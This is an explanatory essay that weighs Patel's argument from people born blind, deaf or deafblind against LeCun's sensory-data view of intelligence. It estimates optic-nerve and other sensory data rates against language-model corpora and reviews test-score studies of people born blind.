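# What people born blind, deaf or deafblind show about how much data general intelligence needs

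## The argument from missing senses

People born without sight, hearing or both take in much less sensory data than other people, yet many grow up with ordinary or outstanding intelligence. AI researchers cite them in a dispute over how much data a machine would need to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn, reason and solve problems across many domains at or above roughly human level. Some infer that the brain learns more than machines do from less data, and that better learning algorithms could close the gap. Others hold that children become capable because of an enormous stream of sights, sounds and touches, which a machine trained only on text never gets.

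The dispute starts from a gap between two numbers. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, estimated that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, and so meets roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel does not spell out the hours and years behind the 200 million, either there or in the recorded version of the essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, but 16 waking hours a day for 18 years reproduces it:

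2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the human figure is nearer 280 million tokens than 200 million, but this correction is small compared with the gap between humans and models. Meta trained its open model Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, which is 200,000 times 200 million. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would give a ratio of 50,000, and it would take 200 trillion to reach the "million fold" difference that Patel mentions. The human figure is, if anything, too high for the early years. Recordings made in young children's homes suggest a few million adult words a year, which comes to tens of millions by the age of 12.

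### Bits, tokens and test scores

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as the toss of a fair coin. A byte is eight bits of storage. A computer typically stores a token in two bytes, or 16 bits, but the token carries less information than that because English is predictable. A reader who sees a "q", for example, can guess that "u" comes next. In ordinary prose each character carries about one bit of information, so a token of four characters carries about four bits. The other twelve are redundancy, meaning data that could be predicted from the rest. Expert typists rely on redundancy and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Video is far more redundant than text because each frame nearly repeats the one before. Two correct figures for the size of the same data stream can therefore differ greatly if one measures storage and the other measures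 information.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience, Patel puts the total at a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. A learner may look efficient because it has a good learning algorithm or because it has good priors, meaning what it assumes or has built in before it sees the data in question, and the driving example doesn't show which of these explains the teenager's advantage.

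"Intelligence" also needs a careful definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, because a developer with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can reach any level of skill. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper on narrow and general ability, gives the standard example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, which beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given the learner's experience and built-in knowledge. A later commentary, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), calls this a good step towards a workable definition and adds that, on this definition, what a person or machine already knows or can do is irrelevant.

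Psychologists approximate general intelligence in people with a battery of cognitive tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits and visual puzzles. The score ranks a person against others of the same age, but it doesn't measure how much data the person needed to reach that level. The tests are also designed for people who can see the puzzles and follow the instructions, so a blind child cannot take the picture-based parts of a standard battery, and a deaf child's verbal score may mostly reflect how much English the child has had access to. On Chollet's definition, a blind adult who reached the same score as a sighted adult with less data would count as the more efficient learner, and therefore the more intelligent, provided that both started with the same priors and that the missing data would have helped with the test.

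### The objection and the reply

The 200,000-fold ratio counts only words, but children also see, hear, touch and move, all day, for years. Patel accepts this objection and estimates that counting all sensory input would bring a person's total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A 40-trillion-token corpus would then be about 4,000 times as large as a person's total at ten billion tokens, and 400 times as large at a hundred billion.

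It is not clear where that sensory estimate comes from. A reader writing as orbital-decay asked about this in crescit_eundo's 2026 discussion thread on *The sample efficiency black hole*, and pointed out that tokens are an artefact of current AI designs and an odd unit for a sense organ. Yann LeCun, a prominent defender of the importance of sensory data, puts a four-year-old's visual intake at about 10^15 bytes. At two bytes a token, that would be 500 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than Patel allows for all the senses over a whole childhood (5,000 times, if Patel's figure is taken as 100 billion). If LeCun's number is the right one to use, the child has had more data than the machine.

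Patel's reply to the complaint does not depend on settling the size of the stream. Blind and deaf people lack a large part of it, whatever its size, and may be less adept at whatever depends on the missing sense, yet have the same general intelligence as everyone else. So, he concludes, the sensory tokens are not really what makes people smart. Written out with its unstated step, the argument runs:

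1. A missing sense removes most of the sensory data that a person would otherwise receive.
2. People who lack that sense from birth or early childhood still reach ordinary general intelligence.
3. If the volume of sensory data were what makes people intelligent, losing most of it would leave them markedly less intelligent.
4. So the volume of sensory data is not what makes people intelligent.

Testing premise 1 requires measuring how many bits per second each sense sends to the brain and how much of that is redundant. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, recalls that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. He adds that he has not double-checked the figures and that the method of calculation is controversial. If they are about right, a totally blind person receives less than 1% of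 the usual sensory data, and a totally deafblind person less than 0.5%. Deaf people fit the premise badly because, by these figures, deafness removes very little of the raw data, though it can deprive a person of language.

Premise 2 depends on cognitive tests of people born blind, studies of deaf children who did and did not have a language from early on, the histories of people such as Helen Keller and Laura Bridgman who lost their sight and hearing as small children, and the much thinner record on people born deafblind. The age at which a person lost a sense matters, because a child who saw for a year and a half has already had a good deal of visual data. Severity also matters, since deafblindness is seldom total.

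Premise 3 is the only premise Patel doesn't state. It could be false if a small fraction of the usual data is enough and the rest adds little, or if touch and conversation provide much the same facts about the world as sight. Experiments that train machines on as much data as a child gets are relevant here, as is whatever evolution has built into the brain before any data arrives.

Patel's second reply is that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, and that this too is enough for full general intelligence. This claim is independent of the four steps above. It depends on how much signing deaf children see and on what happens to those who see hardly any.

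### Where the parties stand

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was chief scientist of Meta's AI research lab, and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's March 2024 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he argued that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, and that everything a child learns in the first few years has nothing to do with language. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold much more wisdom than a byte of video. LeCun answered that the environment is far richer than words can express, and that language has too little bandwidth for a system to build a model of the world from it.

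LeCun has since built a company around this view, which The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes as a $1 billion bet. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that AI systems need to learn from images, video, audio and other noisy data, and from these acquire a "world model", which predicts the state of the world after a given action. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) traces the idea to LeCun's years of work on video prediction, which he chose because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". In the same conversation, he denies that human intelligence is general at all, pointing out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on a Wellesley College computer science site, similarly suggests that training a world model on input from several senses, and then attaching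 a language model to it, might be a path forward.

LeCun makes two claims, and the deprivation cases bear on them differently. One is about the quantity of data, 10^15 bytes. The other is that intelligence cannot appear without grounding in some reality, which he told Fridman could be a simulation. A blind child has plenty of such grounding, so blindness is not evidence against the second claim.

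Patel and Byrnes both think these cases count against explaining human intelligence mainly by abundant sensory data. Byrnes wrote in a 2026 forum comment that people born blind, and deafblind people, are "basically just as smart and competent" as others, except where the missing data is directly relevant. He wants any chart comparing human sensory data with AI training data to include blind and deafblind people, and to count the images that frontier models train on as well as their text. However, he does not rely heavily on this point. He expects AGI to need little computing power mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain does.

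Byrnes was replying to a long forum essay that takes nearly the opposite view, attributing most of the gap to unfair comparison. People arrive at a new task with evolved priors and years of general learning, while the network they are compared with starts from random settings. A child hears words while also seeing, touching and moving, so when someone points at a striped horse and says "zebra", the child already has a concept to attach the word to. A text-only model has to work out what a zebra is from the surrounding text. According to the essay, some gap remains, but known methods will probably close most of it by using more computation. orbital-decay made a related complaint about Patel's ratio, arguing that a person picking up a new skill should be compared with a model learning from examples in its prompt, where one or a few can be enough.

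Byrnes agrees that 30 hours of driving lessons can't be compared directly with millions of hours of driving data. To equalise the data, he imagines giving any existing general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a real car. He says it still would not drive like a person. The essay's author thought there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of a known algorithm could, with about two years of varied driving experience.

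### Earlier versions

Alan Turing made a version of this argument in 1950, in the paper that proposed the imitation game, where a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Turing supposed that the brain uses most of its storage to retain visual impressions, and guessed that a machine could play the game satisfactorily with about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes), "at any rate against a blind man". Turing also thought it would not matter much if a learning machine had no legs or eyes, and cited Helen Keller as proof that education can proceed as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions.

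The argument returned when it began to seem that language models might run short of text. In a forum exchange about GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's early text and image generators, one participant suggested that models would need other media as well. This participant thought deafblind people were not a counterexample, because they can still build a three-dimensional model of the world from touch, smell, balance and the sense of where their limbs are, and evolution may have supplied innate notions such as cause and object. Another participant replied that there is much less to learn from a megabyte of pixels than from a megabyte of text, and that since deafblind people show no mental impairment, anyone who thinks intelligence needs sight and hearing needs a strong argument. The second participant conceded that a deafblind person might still be unable to paint, and that developers would want to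 train on images for such reasons.

In the debate over when AGI will arrive, one writer estimated that a person first trains on about 10^15 bits of low-value sensory data and then, over decades, on about 10^10 bits of much more valuable language. The writer expected AGI to need similar training, including sensory data, because everyday physical understanding feeds into abstract thought. But the writer also thought that Keller's case roughly limits how much sensory data could contribute, and that visual data is highly redundant.

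Another exchange was about whether enough text exists to give a machine a human depth of understanding. One side said it does, since people born blind are not dramatically less intelligent, and suggested that the human mind makes up for limited input by generating most of its own data. The sceptic replied that blindness was the wrong comparison, because every token a language model reads has already been processed by a person, whereas even a blind newborn experiences the world directly. The sceptic thought a closer comparison would be a newborn with no sense of touch and no sense of its own body, and expected such a child's intelligence to suffer.

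## How much data the senses of a seeing and hearing child deliver

LeCun's figure of 10^15 bytes for a four-year-old comes from multiplying a rate by a time. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he cited developmental psychologists for the time: a child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. The rate was 20 megabytes per second for the optic nerve. The forum essay that Byrnes was answering traces this rate to slides for a 2024 lecture, where LeCun assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, counting both eyes, at 10 bytes per second each:

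2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

He compared this with a text corpus of 10^13 tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes (a terabyte is 10^12 bytes). A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. On these figures, the child has had about 57 times as much data as the model.

LeCun has since put the two amounts about equal. The Next Web reported that at a conference in Paris in 2026, he estimated all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes, or 400,000 years of reading, and said that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through sight. Over 16,000 hours, that is roughly 2 megabytes per second, or one byte per second per fibre, a tenth of the earlier rate. His figure for text is five times the earlier one. Part of that increase may come from a change in the number of bytes counted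 per token. At the 2024 reading pace, 400,000 years would cover about 24 trillion tokens, which equal 10^14 bytes only if each token counts as four bytes, about the size of its text stored as plain characters.

Before the tenfold cut, a 2024 forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, had already checked the figure of 20 megabytes per second and found an estimate of 8.75 megabits per second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes per second for both. The post added that the actual information content was probably orders of magnitude lower still.

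Because the two totals are about equal, LeCun's case for video depends on what the data contain. He accepts that video is redundant, but thinks it contains a lot of information about how the world works, so children can learn about gravity, motion and the behaviour of objects without anyone labelling anything. In his conversation with Manyika, he said that in his early work he had hoped a system that learned to predict what happens next in a video would have to discover that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently.

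Predicting every pixel didn't work because the earlier frames of a video don't determine every detail of the later ones, such as the texture of a carpet that comes into view as the camera pans across a room. LeCun's current design, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), converts each scene into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, leaving out unpredictable details. This is a problem for the byte count, because much of the 10^14 bytes must be such details, which LeCun designed JEPA to discard.

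### Measuring the optic nerve

The best measurement behind the lower rate comes from guinea pigs. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) projected short films onto guinea pig retinas and used electrodes to record the electrical pulses, or spikes, of retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. The films imitated how an image moves across the eye when the gaze jumps, when the animal moves past scenery, when an object moves by itself, and when the eye drifts slightly while fixed on one point. Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds and ran 60 to 100 times.

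Repeating the film let Koch and colleagues separate signal from noise. A cell that fires in many different patterns during a film might be sending a lot of information or might be erratic. Patterns that recur at the same moment in each showing carry information about the film, while variation between showings is noise. Koch and colleagues cut the recordings into 5-millisecond steps, calculated the total variety of the firing patterns in bits per second, and subtracted the part that came from noise.

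Each cell transmitted 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on which of seven types it belonged to. This rate varied little from film to film. Noise took away about 65% of the information a cell could have carried at its firing rate, and correlations among its own spikes took away another 9%, leaving roughly a quarter.

To get from single cells to the whole nerve, the team estimated how many cells of each type a guinea pig has. Its optic nerve contains about 100,000 fibres. Some 6,000 belong to the type with the highest rate, about 13 bits per second, and contribute 78,000 bits per second. The slower types send less per cell but are far more numerous, and together they account for 64% of the total. Roughly 30% of the fibres belong to types the team had not identified, and the team assigned these an average rate of 9 bits per second. The sum was 875,000 bits per second, or 8.75 per fibre.

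A human optic nerve has about a million fibres, ten times as many as a guinea pig's. If human cells carry as much data as guinea pig cells, one human eye sends 8.75 million bits per second. Koch and colleagues said only that this is roughly the rate of an Ethernet connection. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) rounds it to 10^7 bits per second.

This total is probably too high because it treats every fibre as an independent channel. Neighbouring ganglion cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene, and natural scenes change little from one patch to the next, so neighbours often carry some of the same information, which is counted twice when their rates are added. Koch and colleagues knew this and offered the sum to give a sense of scale. The total also includes almost all of the redundancy over time, because they analysed firing patterns at most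 40 milliseconds long. A child who sees the same kitchen every morning can predict most of what it will look like tomorrow, but the estimate does not subtract this predictable information.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a higher estimate for the optic nerve, 100 megabits per second "or less" for one eye. This is a million fibres multiplied by 50 spikes per second and 2 bits per spike. But 50 spikes per second is a rate that a particularly strong stimulus can produce, and the guinea pig cells averaged between 3 and 10 during natural scenes. LeCun's original rate of 80 megabits per second for each eye was therefore close to the most that the nerve could carry, and about ten times what it seems to carry in ordinary seeing.

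### Vision against text at age 12

An appendix to the forum essay that Byrnes was answering replaces LeCun's inputs one at a time and extends the total to age 12. The first column below uses LeCun's rates, and the second uses the corrected ones.

| Step | LeCun's 2024 inputs | Corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres per eye | 1 million | 1 million |
| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Multiplier for the second eye | 2 | 1.2 |
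| Bits per second, both eyes | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^7 |
| Seconds awake by age 12 | 2 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Vision by age 12 | 4,000 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Text corpus | 10^13 tokens | 4 × 10^13 tokens |
| Text at two bytes a token | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
| Vision divided by text | 200 | about 4 |

Most of these steps hold up. Two hundred million seconds is a little under 13 waking hours a day, which is reasonable for an average over childhood. Using 8.75 bits per fibre instead of 10 would lower the visual total to about 260 terabytes. The multiplier of 1.2 is the essay author's own allowance for the fact that both eyes see mostly the same scene, and no measurement stands behind it. Counting one eye only would give 250 terabytes, and counting both in full 500. The larger corpus is that of Llama 4 Scout. (One figure in the appendix is wrong: 10^13 tokens at 4 bits each make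 4 × 10^13 bits, where the author has 8 × 10^13. None of the ratios depends on it.)

The author prefers a different comparison, which is less secure. At about 4 bits of information per token, the 80 terabytes of stored text shrink to 20, and vision comes out 15 times as large as text. But this step removes nearly all the redundancy in the text, while the visual figure leaves out only the redundancy within single cells over spans of up to 40 milliseconds. If the remaining redundancy in vision is more than 15-fold, which is quite plausible for someone who spends most days in the same few rooms, the corpus contains more information than the child's visual history. The author acknowledges that this redundancy still has to be removed, and concludes only that the two are within roughly a factor of ten of each other.

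The evidence supports little more than a rough comparison. Patel counts only words and finds that a large language model has received far more data than a child, while LeCun's 2024 count puts the child far ahead. With a realistic data rate for the optic nerve, a sighted 12-year-old and a large language model have received broadly similar amounts of data.

### How much of it a person uses

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, started their calculation further out than the optic nerve, at the light-sensitive cells of the eye. One human cone (the kind of cell that handles colour and daylight vision) can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million cones, which gives 1.6 gigabits per second. The circuits of the retina reduce this at least tenfold before the signal leaves the eye.

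They then measured behaviour by asking how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, which is 10 bits per second at five characters a word and one bit a character. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspect it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so they take in 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards managed 18 bits per second, and the record holder for memorising strings of binary digits about 5. Reading runs at 28 to 45 bits per second, and recognising objects at 30 to 50 over half a second. Every figure in Zheng and Meister's survey lies between about 5 and 50 bits per second, and they settle on 10 as typical, while the senses gather about 100 million times as much.

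"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the same rate to calculate a limit on what anyone could learn in a lifetime. A person who took in 10 bits every second, without sleeping, for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, which is less than 4 gigabytes. The paper describes this as learning at the pace of a memory champion, but at the card champion's 18 bits per second the total would be 7 gigabytes. At 10 bits per second, counting only waking hours, a child would acquire 250 megabytes by age 12, about a millionth of the 300 terabytes that the optic nerves have delivered by then.

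Zheng and Meister argue that even what people absorb from vision without being aware of it amounts to little information. They cite kittens that experimenters raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to suit. Edges in a normal environment occur at every angle across 180 degrees, while those in the striped one covered a range of about 40, so a kitten that had learned the new distribution perfectly would have acquired log2(180/40), or about two bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other visual statistics, such as the typical spread of colours, are just as compact, because they hold everywhere in the field of view and the brain needs to learn them only once.

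This works for the orientation of edges, but it isn't obvious that it extends to what dogs look like or how water pours. Learning something can also take much more data than the resulting knowledge contains. For example, estimating how often a bent coin lands heads to within one percentage point takes around 10,000 tosses, each of which delivers up to one bit, but the answer holds only about six bits. Similarly, a kitten may need to see a very large number of edges to extract its two bits. So even if the 4-gigabyte figure is correct, it only limits how much a person can retain from experience, and they may need more than 4 gigabytes of experience to learn that much.

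The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski have objected to the figure of 10 bits per second itself. As Xie and Alanwar summarise their comment, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information throughput. Staying upright on uneven ground, for example, takes continuous small corrections that the card and typing records would not capture. Sauerbrei nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The objection matters most for infants, who spend much of their time learning to control their bodies, and less for cognitive tests, where nearly all the scored work is deliberate.

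### The other senses

Physiologists have studied the optic nerve much more closely than the other channels. The only figures covering all five senses come from the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann, who estimated in the 1980s the rate at which each sense sends information to the brain. The science writer Tor Nørretranders later popularised these estimates. The last two columns below are calculated from Zimmermann's rates and the same 2 × 10^8 waking seconds.

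| Sense | Bits per second | Share of total | Terabytes by age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 10^7 | 89.3% | 250 |
| Touch | 10^6 | 8.9% | 25 |
| Hearing | 10^5 | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| Smell | 10^5 | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| Taste | 10^3 | 0.01% | 0.025 |

Taking senses away gives the following totals.

| Senses missing | Bits per second left | Share left | Terabytes by age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,201,000 | 100% | 280 |
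| Hearing | 11,101,000 | 99.1% | 278 |
| Sight | 1,201,000 | 10.7% | 30 |
| Sight and hearing | 1,101,000 | 9.8% | 27.5 |

Blindness therefore removes most of the data, as premise 1 of the argument requires. Losing hearing as well raises the share removed by less than one percentage point.

A child who could neither see nor hear would still receive about 27 terabytes of data by age 12, nearly all through the skin. That is more than the 20 terabytes of text in LeCun's 2024 comparison, and about a third of the storage that Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens take up. If these figures are right, deafblind people show that a person can do without nine tenths of the usual data, but not that a person can manage on less data than a language model gets, unless touch is so redundant that most of its terabytes should not count.

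Everything here depends on the figure for touch, which is old and poorly supported. Xie and Alanwar report that no modern estimate exists for touch as a whole. The available evidence is a count of about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve units in the hairless skin of one hand, and measurements showing that a single unit conveys between a fraction of a bit and about one bit per contact about the direction of a force or the curve of a surface.

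If each of the 34,000 touch fibres in both hands carried 10 bits per second, like a fibre in the optic nerve, the hands would supply 340,000 bits per second, and the rest of the skin might well bring the total to Zimmermann's million. But a touch fibre is idle when nothing is pressing on its patch of skin. If each fibre instead carried one bit per contact, with one contact per second, the hands would supply 34,000 bits per second, or less than one terabyte by age 12. Both assumptions are defensible, and the resulting estimates for the hands differ by a factor of ten.

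The data rate of hearing is similarly uncertain. The auditory nerve has about 31,000 fibres, and an estimate from the 1950s put the ear at about 8,000 bits per second, a twelfth of Zimmermann's figure. A CD-quality recording takes 705,600 bits per second for one ear. Speech stays intelligible when telephone systems compress it to between about 5,000 and 24,000 bits per second. The words themselves amount to about 39 bits per second in each of the 17 languages researchers have compared.

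This partly explains why informed people disagree so much about how much data a blind person is missing. LeCun told Fridman that touch has "a similar bandwidth" to vision, with audio a little below, which would leave a blind child more than half of the usual data. The forum essay's guess was that all the other senses together would about double the visual total, which also leaves half. Zimmermann's figures leave 11%. Byrnes's recollection that vision supplies more than 99% leaves under 1%. If vision delivers 10^7 bits per second, all the other senses together would then have to deliver less than about 100,000 bits per second, a twelfth of what Zimmermann allowed. That is possible with the low estimates for touch and hearing, and little from smell. Another way to reach 99% is to measure vision at the cones and the other senses at the nerve, but that comparison is unfair because it counts visual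 data that the retina discards before it reaches the brain.

All of these totals leave out the sense of balance, the sense of where one's limbs are, and signals from inside the body, for which no one seems to have a good number. Blind people keep all three, so if Zimmermann was right about the other senses, they keep more than 11% of the input. Visual areas take up about 27% of the human cortex, according to Xie and Alanwar, which is a smaller share than vision's 89% of the input.

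### What the measures predict for a person born blind

If people are intelligent because of the volume of sensory data they receive, how far a person born blind should fall behind sighted people depends on where one measures that volume.

Measured at the receptors, blindness removes nearly all of a child's sensory data. The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* estimates 1.3 gigabits per second for 130 million light-sensitive cells, 8 bits per second for each of 4 million touch receptors, and 1.4 megabits per second for sound. (The touch figures multiply to 4 megabytes per second, though the post gives 5.) Without sight, about 2.5% of the total remains. At that rate, an 18-year-old blind from birth would have received as much raw data as a sighted baby receives in its first five or six months. Blind adults think far better than babies do, so any benefit from raw volume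 must level off very early.

The prediction is less extreme if data is measured as nerve output. With 11% of the usual flow, the blind 18-year-old has had about as much data as a sighted child just under two. Byrnes's figure of 1% makes the equivalent a sighted two-month-old, and LeCun's view of touch makes it a child of about eleven. A theory that ties intelligence to this volume predicts that the blind 18-year-old should score lower than sighted peers on any good test, including tests without pictures, though how much lower would depend on how quickly extra data stops helping. An ordinary score would count against the theory, unless 30 terabytes of touch, sound and smell is already enough.

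If only the information a person uses counts, blindness need not reduce the total. Speech alone can supply the ten bits per second, since Zheng and Meister put the comprehension of spoken English at about 13 bits per second. They apply the same reasoning to devices for blind people. Implants that feed camera images into the retina have left every patient legally blind, and Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could instead tell the user in words which objects and people are present and where, which was already practical in 2018. However, a sighted person selects those ten bits from much more information, some of which, like the colour of a wall or the shape of a distant hill, is hard to get in any other way. On this measure, a person born blind should reach ordinary general intelligence and fall short only on questions whose answers come mainly through sight.

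## People born blind

Blind children can't take the picture-based subtests that make up a large part of a standard intelligence test. The Wechsler scales, the most widely used family of such tests, have long combined four groups of subtests into a child's IQ. Two of them, perceptual reasoning and processing speed, use patterned blocks, picture puzzles and printed symbols. The other two, verbal comprehension and working memory (the ability to hold items in mind while doing something with them), need only speech, and psychologists usually give blind children these two alone. Researchers who report that blind people have ordinary intelligence have therefore mostly measured half of what the full test measures, without the puzzles meant to depend least on schooling.

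### Test scores

Rindermann, Ackermann and te Nijenhuis (2020), in *Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?*, gave both spoken scales to 249 children aged 6 to 16 in South Africa and Austria. For working memory, the children repeated strings of digits forwards and backwards, and put jumbled letters and numbers in order. For verbal comprehension, they defined words, said what two things had in common, and answered questions about social rules and everyday problems. The test makers set the average for each scale at 100, and about two thirds of children score between 85 and 115.

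| | Blind (64) | Partially sighted (89) | Sighted (96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 118.6 | 107.7 | 104.8 |
| Verbal comprehension | 83.0 | 82.6 | 95.5 |
| Average of the two | 100.8 | 95.2 | 100.2 |

The match between blind and sighted children in the bottom row depends partly on how the scores are averaged. Verbal comprehension has three subtests and working memory has two. If each subtest counts equally, the blind children score 97 and the sighted children 99, which is still a small gap.

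Limited access to written knowledge seems a likelier cause of the low verbal scores than missing visual data. The partially sighted children had received a good deal more visual data than the blind ones, but they did no better in either country. Both groups have trouble accessing print, and nearly all of the children went to special schools or classes. The sample also does not closely match congenital blindness, because "blind" here meant sharpness of vision below a twentieth of normal, and a quarter of the visually disabled children had lost their sight after birth.

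Other samples don't show the verbal deficit. *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* reports an average of 108 on the same verbal scale for Italian children with visual impairment from birth, eight of them blind and thirteen with low vision. *Modification and Validation of an Autism Observational Assessment Including ADOS-2®* (Dale, Sakkalou and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 97 for 90 British children aged four to seven with congenital eye disease. The team had to alter the test, using real objects in place of pictures, dropping the question "what colour is grass?", and asking how many ears the child had instead of how many eyes. Ten more children in the study were functioning at too low a level to take the test, so 97 is somewhat too high for the group as a whole. Most of the children who did take it had some sight.

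*Superior Verbal but Not Nonverbal Memory in Congenital Blindness* (Arcos, Harhen and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful comparison among adults. It compared 20 people born blind, 12 of whom could not perceive light, with 22 blindfolded sighted people. The blind participants took the vocabulary tests in Braille. They scored 89% on synonyms, compared with 82% for the sighted participants. The blind and sighted groups scored 79% and 78% on antonyms, and 68% and 71% on analogies such as "wrist is to shoulder as ankle is to...". None of these differences was statistically significant. However, the researchers recruited the blind participants at conventions of the National Federation of the Blind and matched the two groups on education, at about 16 years each. People with the same amount of schooling tend to have similar vocabularies, so the result shows that people born blind can reach this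 level, but not how many do.

The memory advantage is more striking because it doesn't come from matching the groups on education. The blind group recalled more letters in the right order, both forwards and backwards. They did so even when they had to judge whether a sum such as "5 × 3 + 8 = 23" was correct before each new letter, which should have stopped them from rehearsing the list. They also judged the sums more accurately. But most of the advantage disappeared when meaningless noises replaced the letters. Bower's *Blind people excel at serial recall* describes a similar experiment by the neuroscientist Noa Raz's team, in which 19 people born blind recalled much longer sequences from a 20-word list than 19 sighted people did. Raz's team attributed this to practice, since a blind person who can't glance at a sign or a label has to remember what it said. Simultaneous interpreters also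 have unusually good verbal memory. The result therefore isn't evidence that blind people are more intelligent in general, but it does show that verbal memory can develop to a very high level without sight.

People born blind score lower than sighted people on some tests. *Deductive Reasoning and Working Memory Skills in Individuals with Blindness* compared people born blind, people who lost their sight later, sighted people and a blindfolded group. Those born blind had the best memory scores but did worse than the sighted group on one of two reasoning tasks. The blindfolded group also did worse on that task, which suggests that the difficulty came more from being unable to see during the task than from lifelong blindness.

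Spatial tasks show a more convincing gap. In *Spatial Memory and Blindness*, sighted people beat blind people at a game of remembering where sounds came from, even though the game needs no vision. *Standardized and Experimental Tools to Assess Spatial Cognition in Visually Impaired Children* describes a Dutch intelligence test for visually impaired children, with 13 subtests including map questions and puzzles. Blind children scored lower on its spatial parts than children with low vision. On other spatial tasks the differences are slight. *Spatial Language Processing in the Blind* cites work in which blind and sighted people could both remember positions on a grid, though the sighted people pictured the grid and the blind people kept track of coordinates.

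### Eye disease and brain damage

Most of these researchers excluded children with other disabilities, who make up the majority of blind children. According to *Early childhood blindness etiologies and comorbidity* (2016), nearly three in four Swedish children who were blind from birth or soon after had at least one other impairment, most commonly intellectual disability or autism. In richer countries, about half of severe congenital visual impairment comes from disease of the eye, the retina or the front of the optic nerve, and the other half from injury to the brain or faults in its visual pathways. Among the children with brain-related visual impairment in *Chronic cortical visual impairment*, 53% had seizures and 26% had cerebral palsy. If such a child also has a low IQ, the same injury may have caused both, so the case provides little evidence about the effects of missing visual data.

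Eye disorders can also involve the brain, because the retina and optic nerve develop as outgrowths of it and some of the genes involved act in both the eye and the brain. Clinicians call an eye disorder "simple" if it has no known brain involvement and "complex" if it does. In the study by Dale and colleagues, 9% of the children with simple disorders had not reached fluent speech by ages four to seven, compared with 47% of those with complex ones.

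A diagnosis alone is weak evidence about a blind person's intellectual ability. *Oculocutaneous albinism* mentions older studies that found intellectual disability in half of patients with Leber congenital amaurosis, an inherited disease of the retina, and in none of the people with albinism, who usually keep a fair amount of sight. The difference in sight could explain this, though the paper gives brain anomalies as the more probable cause. But ten of the 20 blind adults in the study by Arcos and colleagues had Leber congenital amaurosis, and all ten had at least 13 years of education.

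It is fair to leave people with brain damage out of the argument from missing senses, because a harmful shortage of data would also affect people with undamaged brains.

### Setbacks and autism-like traits

Some children with no obvious brain damage do develop badly. Cass, Sonksen and McConachie (1994), in *Developmental setback in severe visual impairment*, used 15 years of records from a London clinic to identify 102 children who had no other disability and seemed to be developing normally when first seen, before 16 months of age. Cass (1996), in *Visual Impairment and Autism*, reported at a conference that 31% of the children who remained blind later went backwards or stalled, compared with 5% of those whose sight improved and none of those who had somewhat better sight from the start.

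The trouble began in the second or third year of life. One boy spoke in sentences of five or six words at two. By then he had lost what little sight he once had and had been through several operations. Soon after his second birthday he stopped speaking and understanding speech, and he never recovered. In other children, vocabulary and problem-solving continued to develop while conversation became more and more disordered. One girl was well ahead of other blind children in expressive language at two, but by four she no longer began any meaningful communication.

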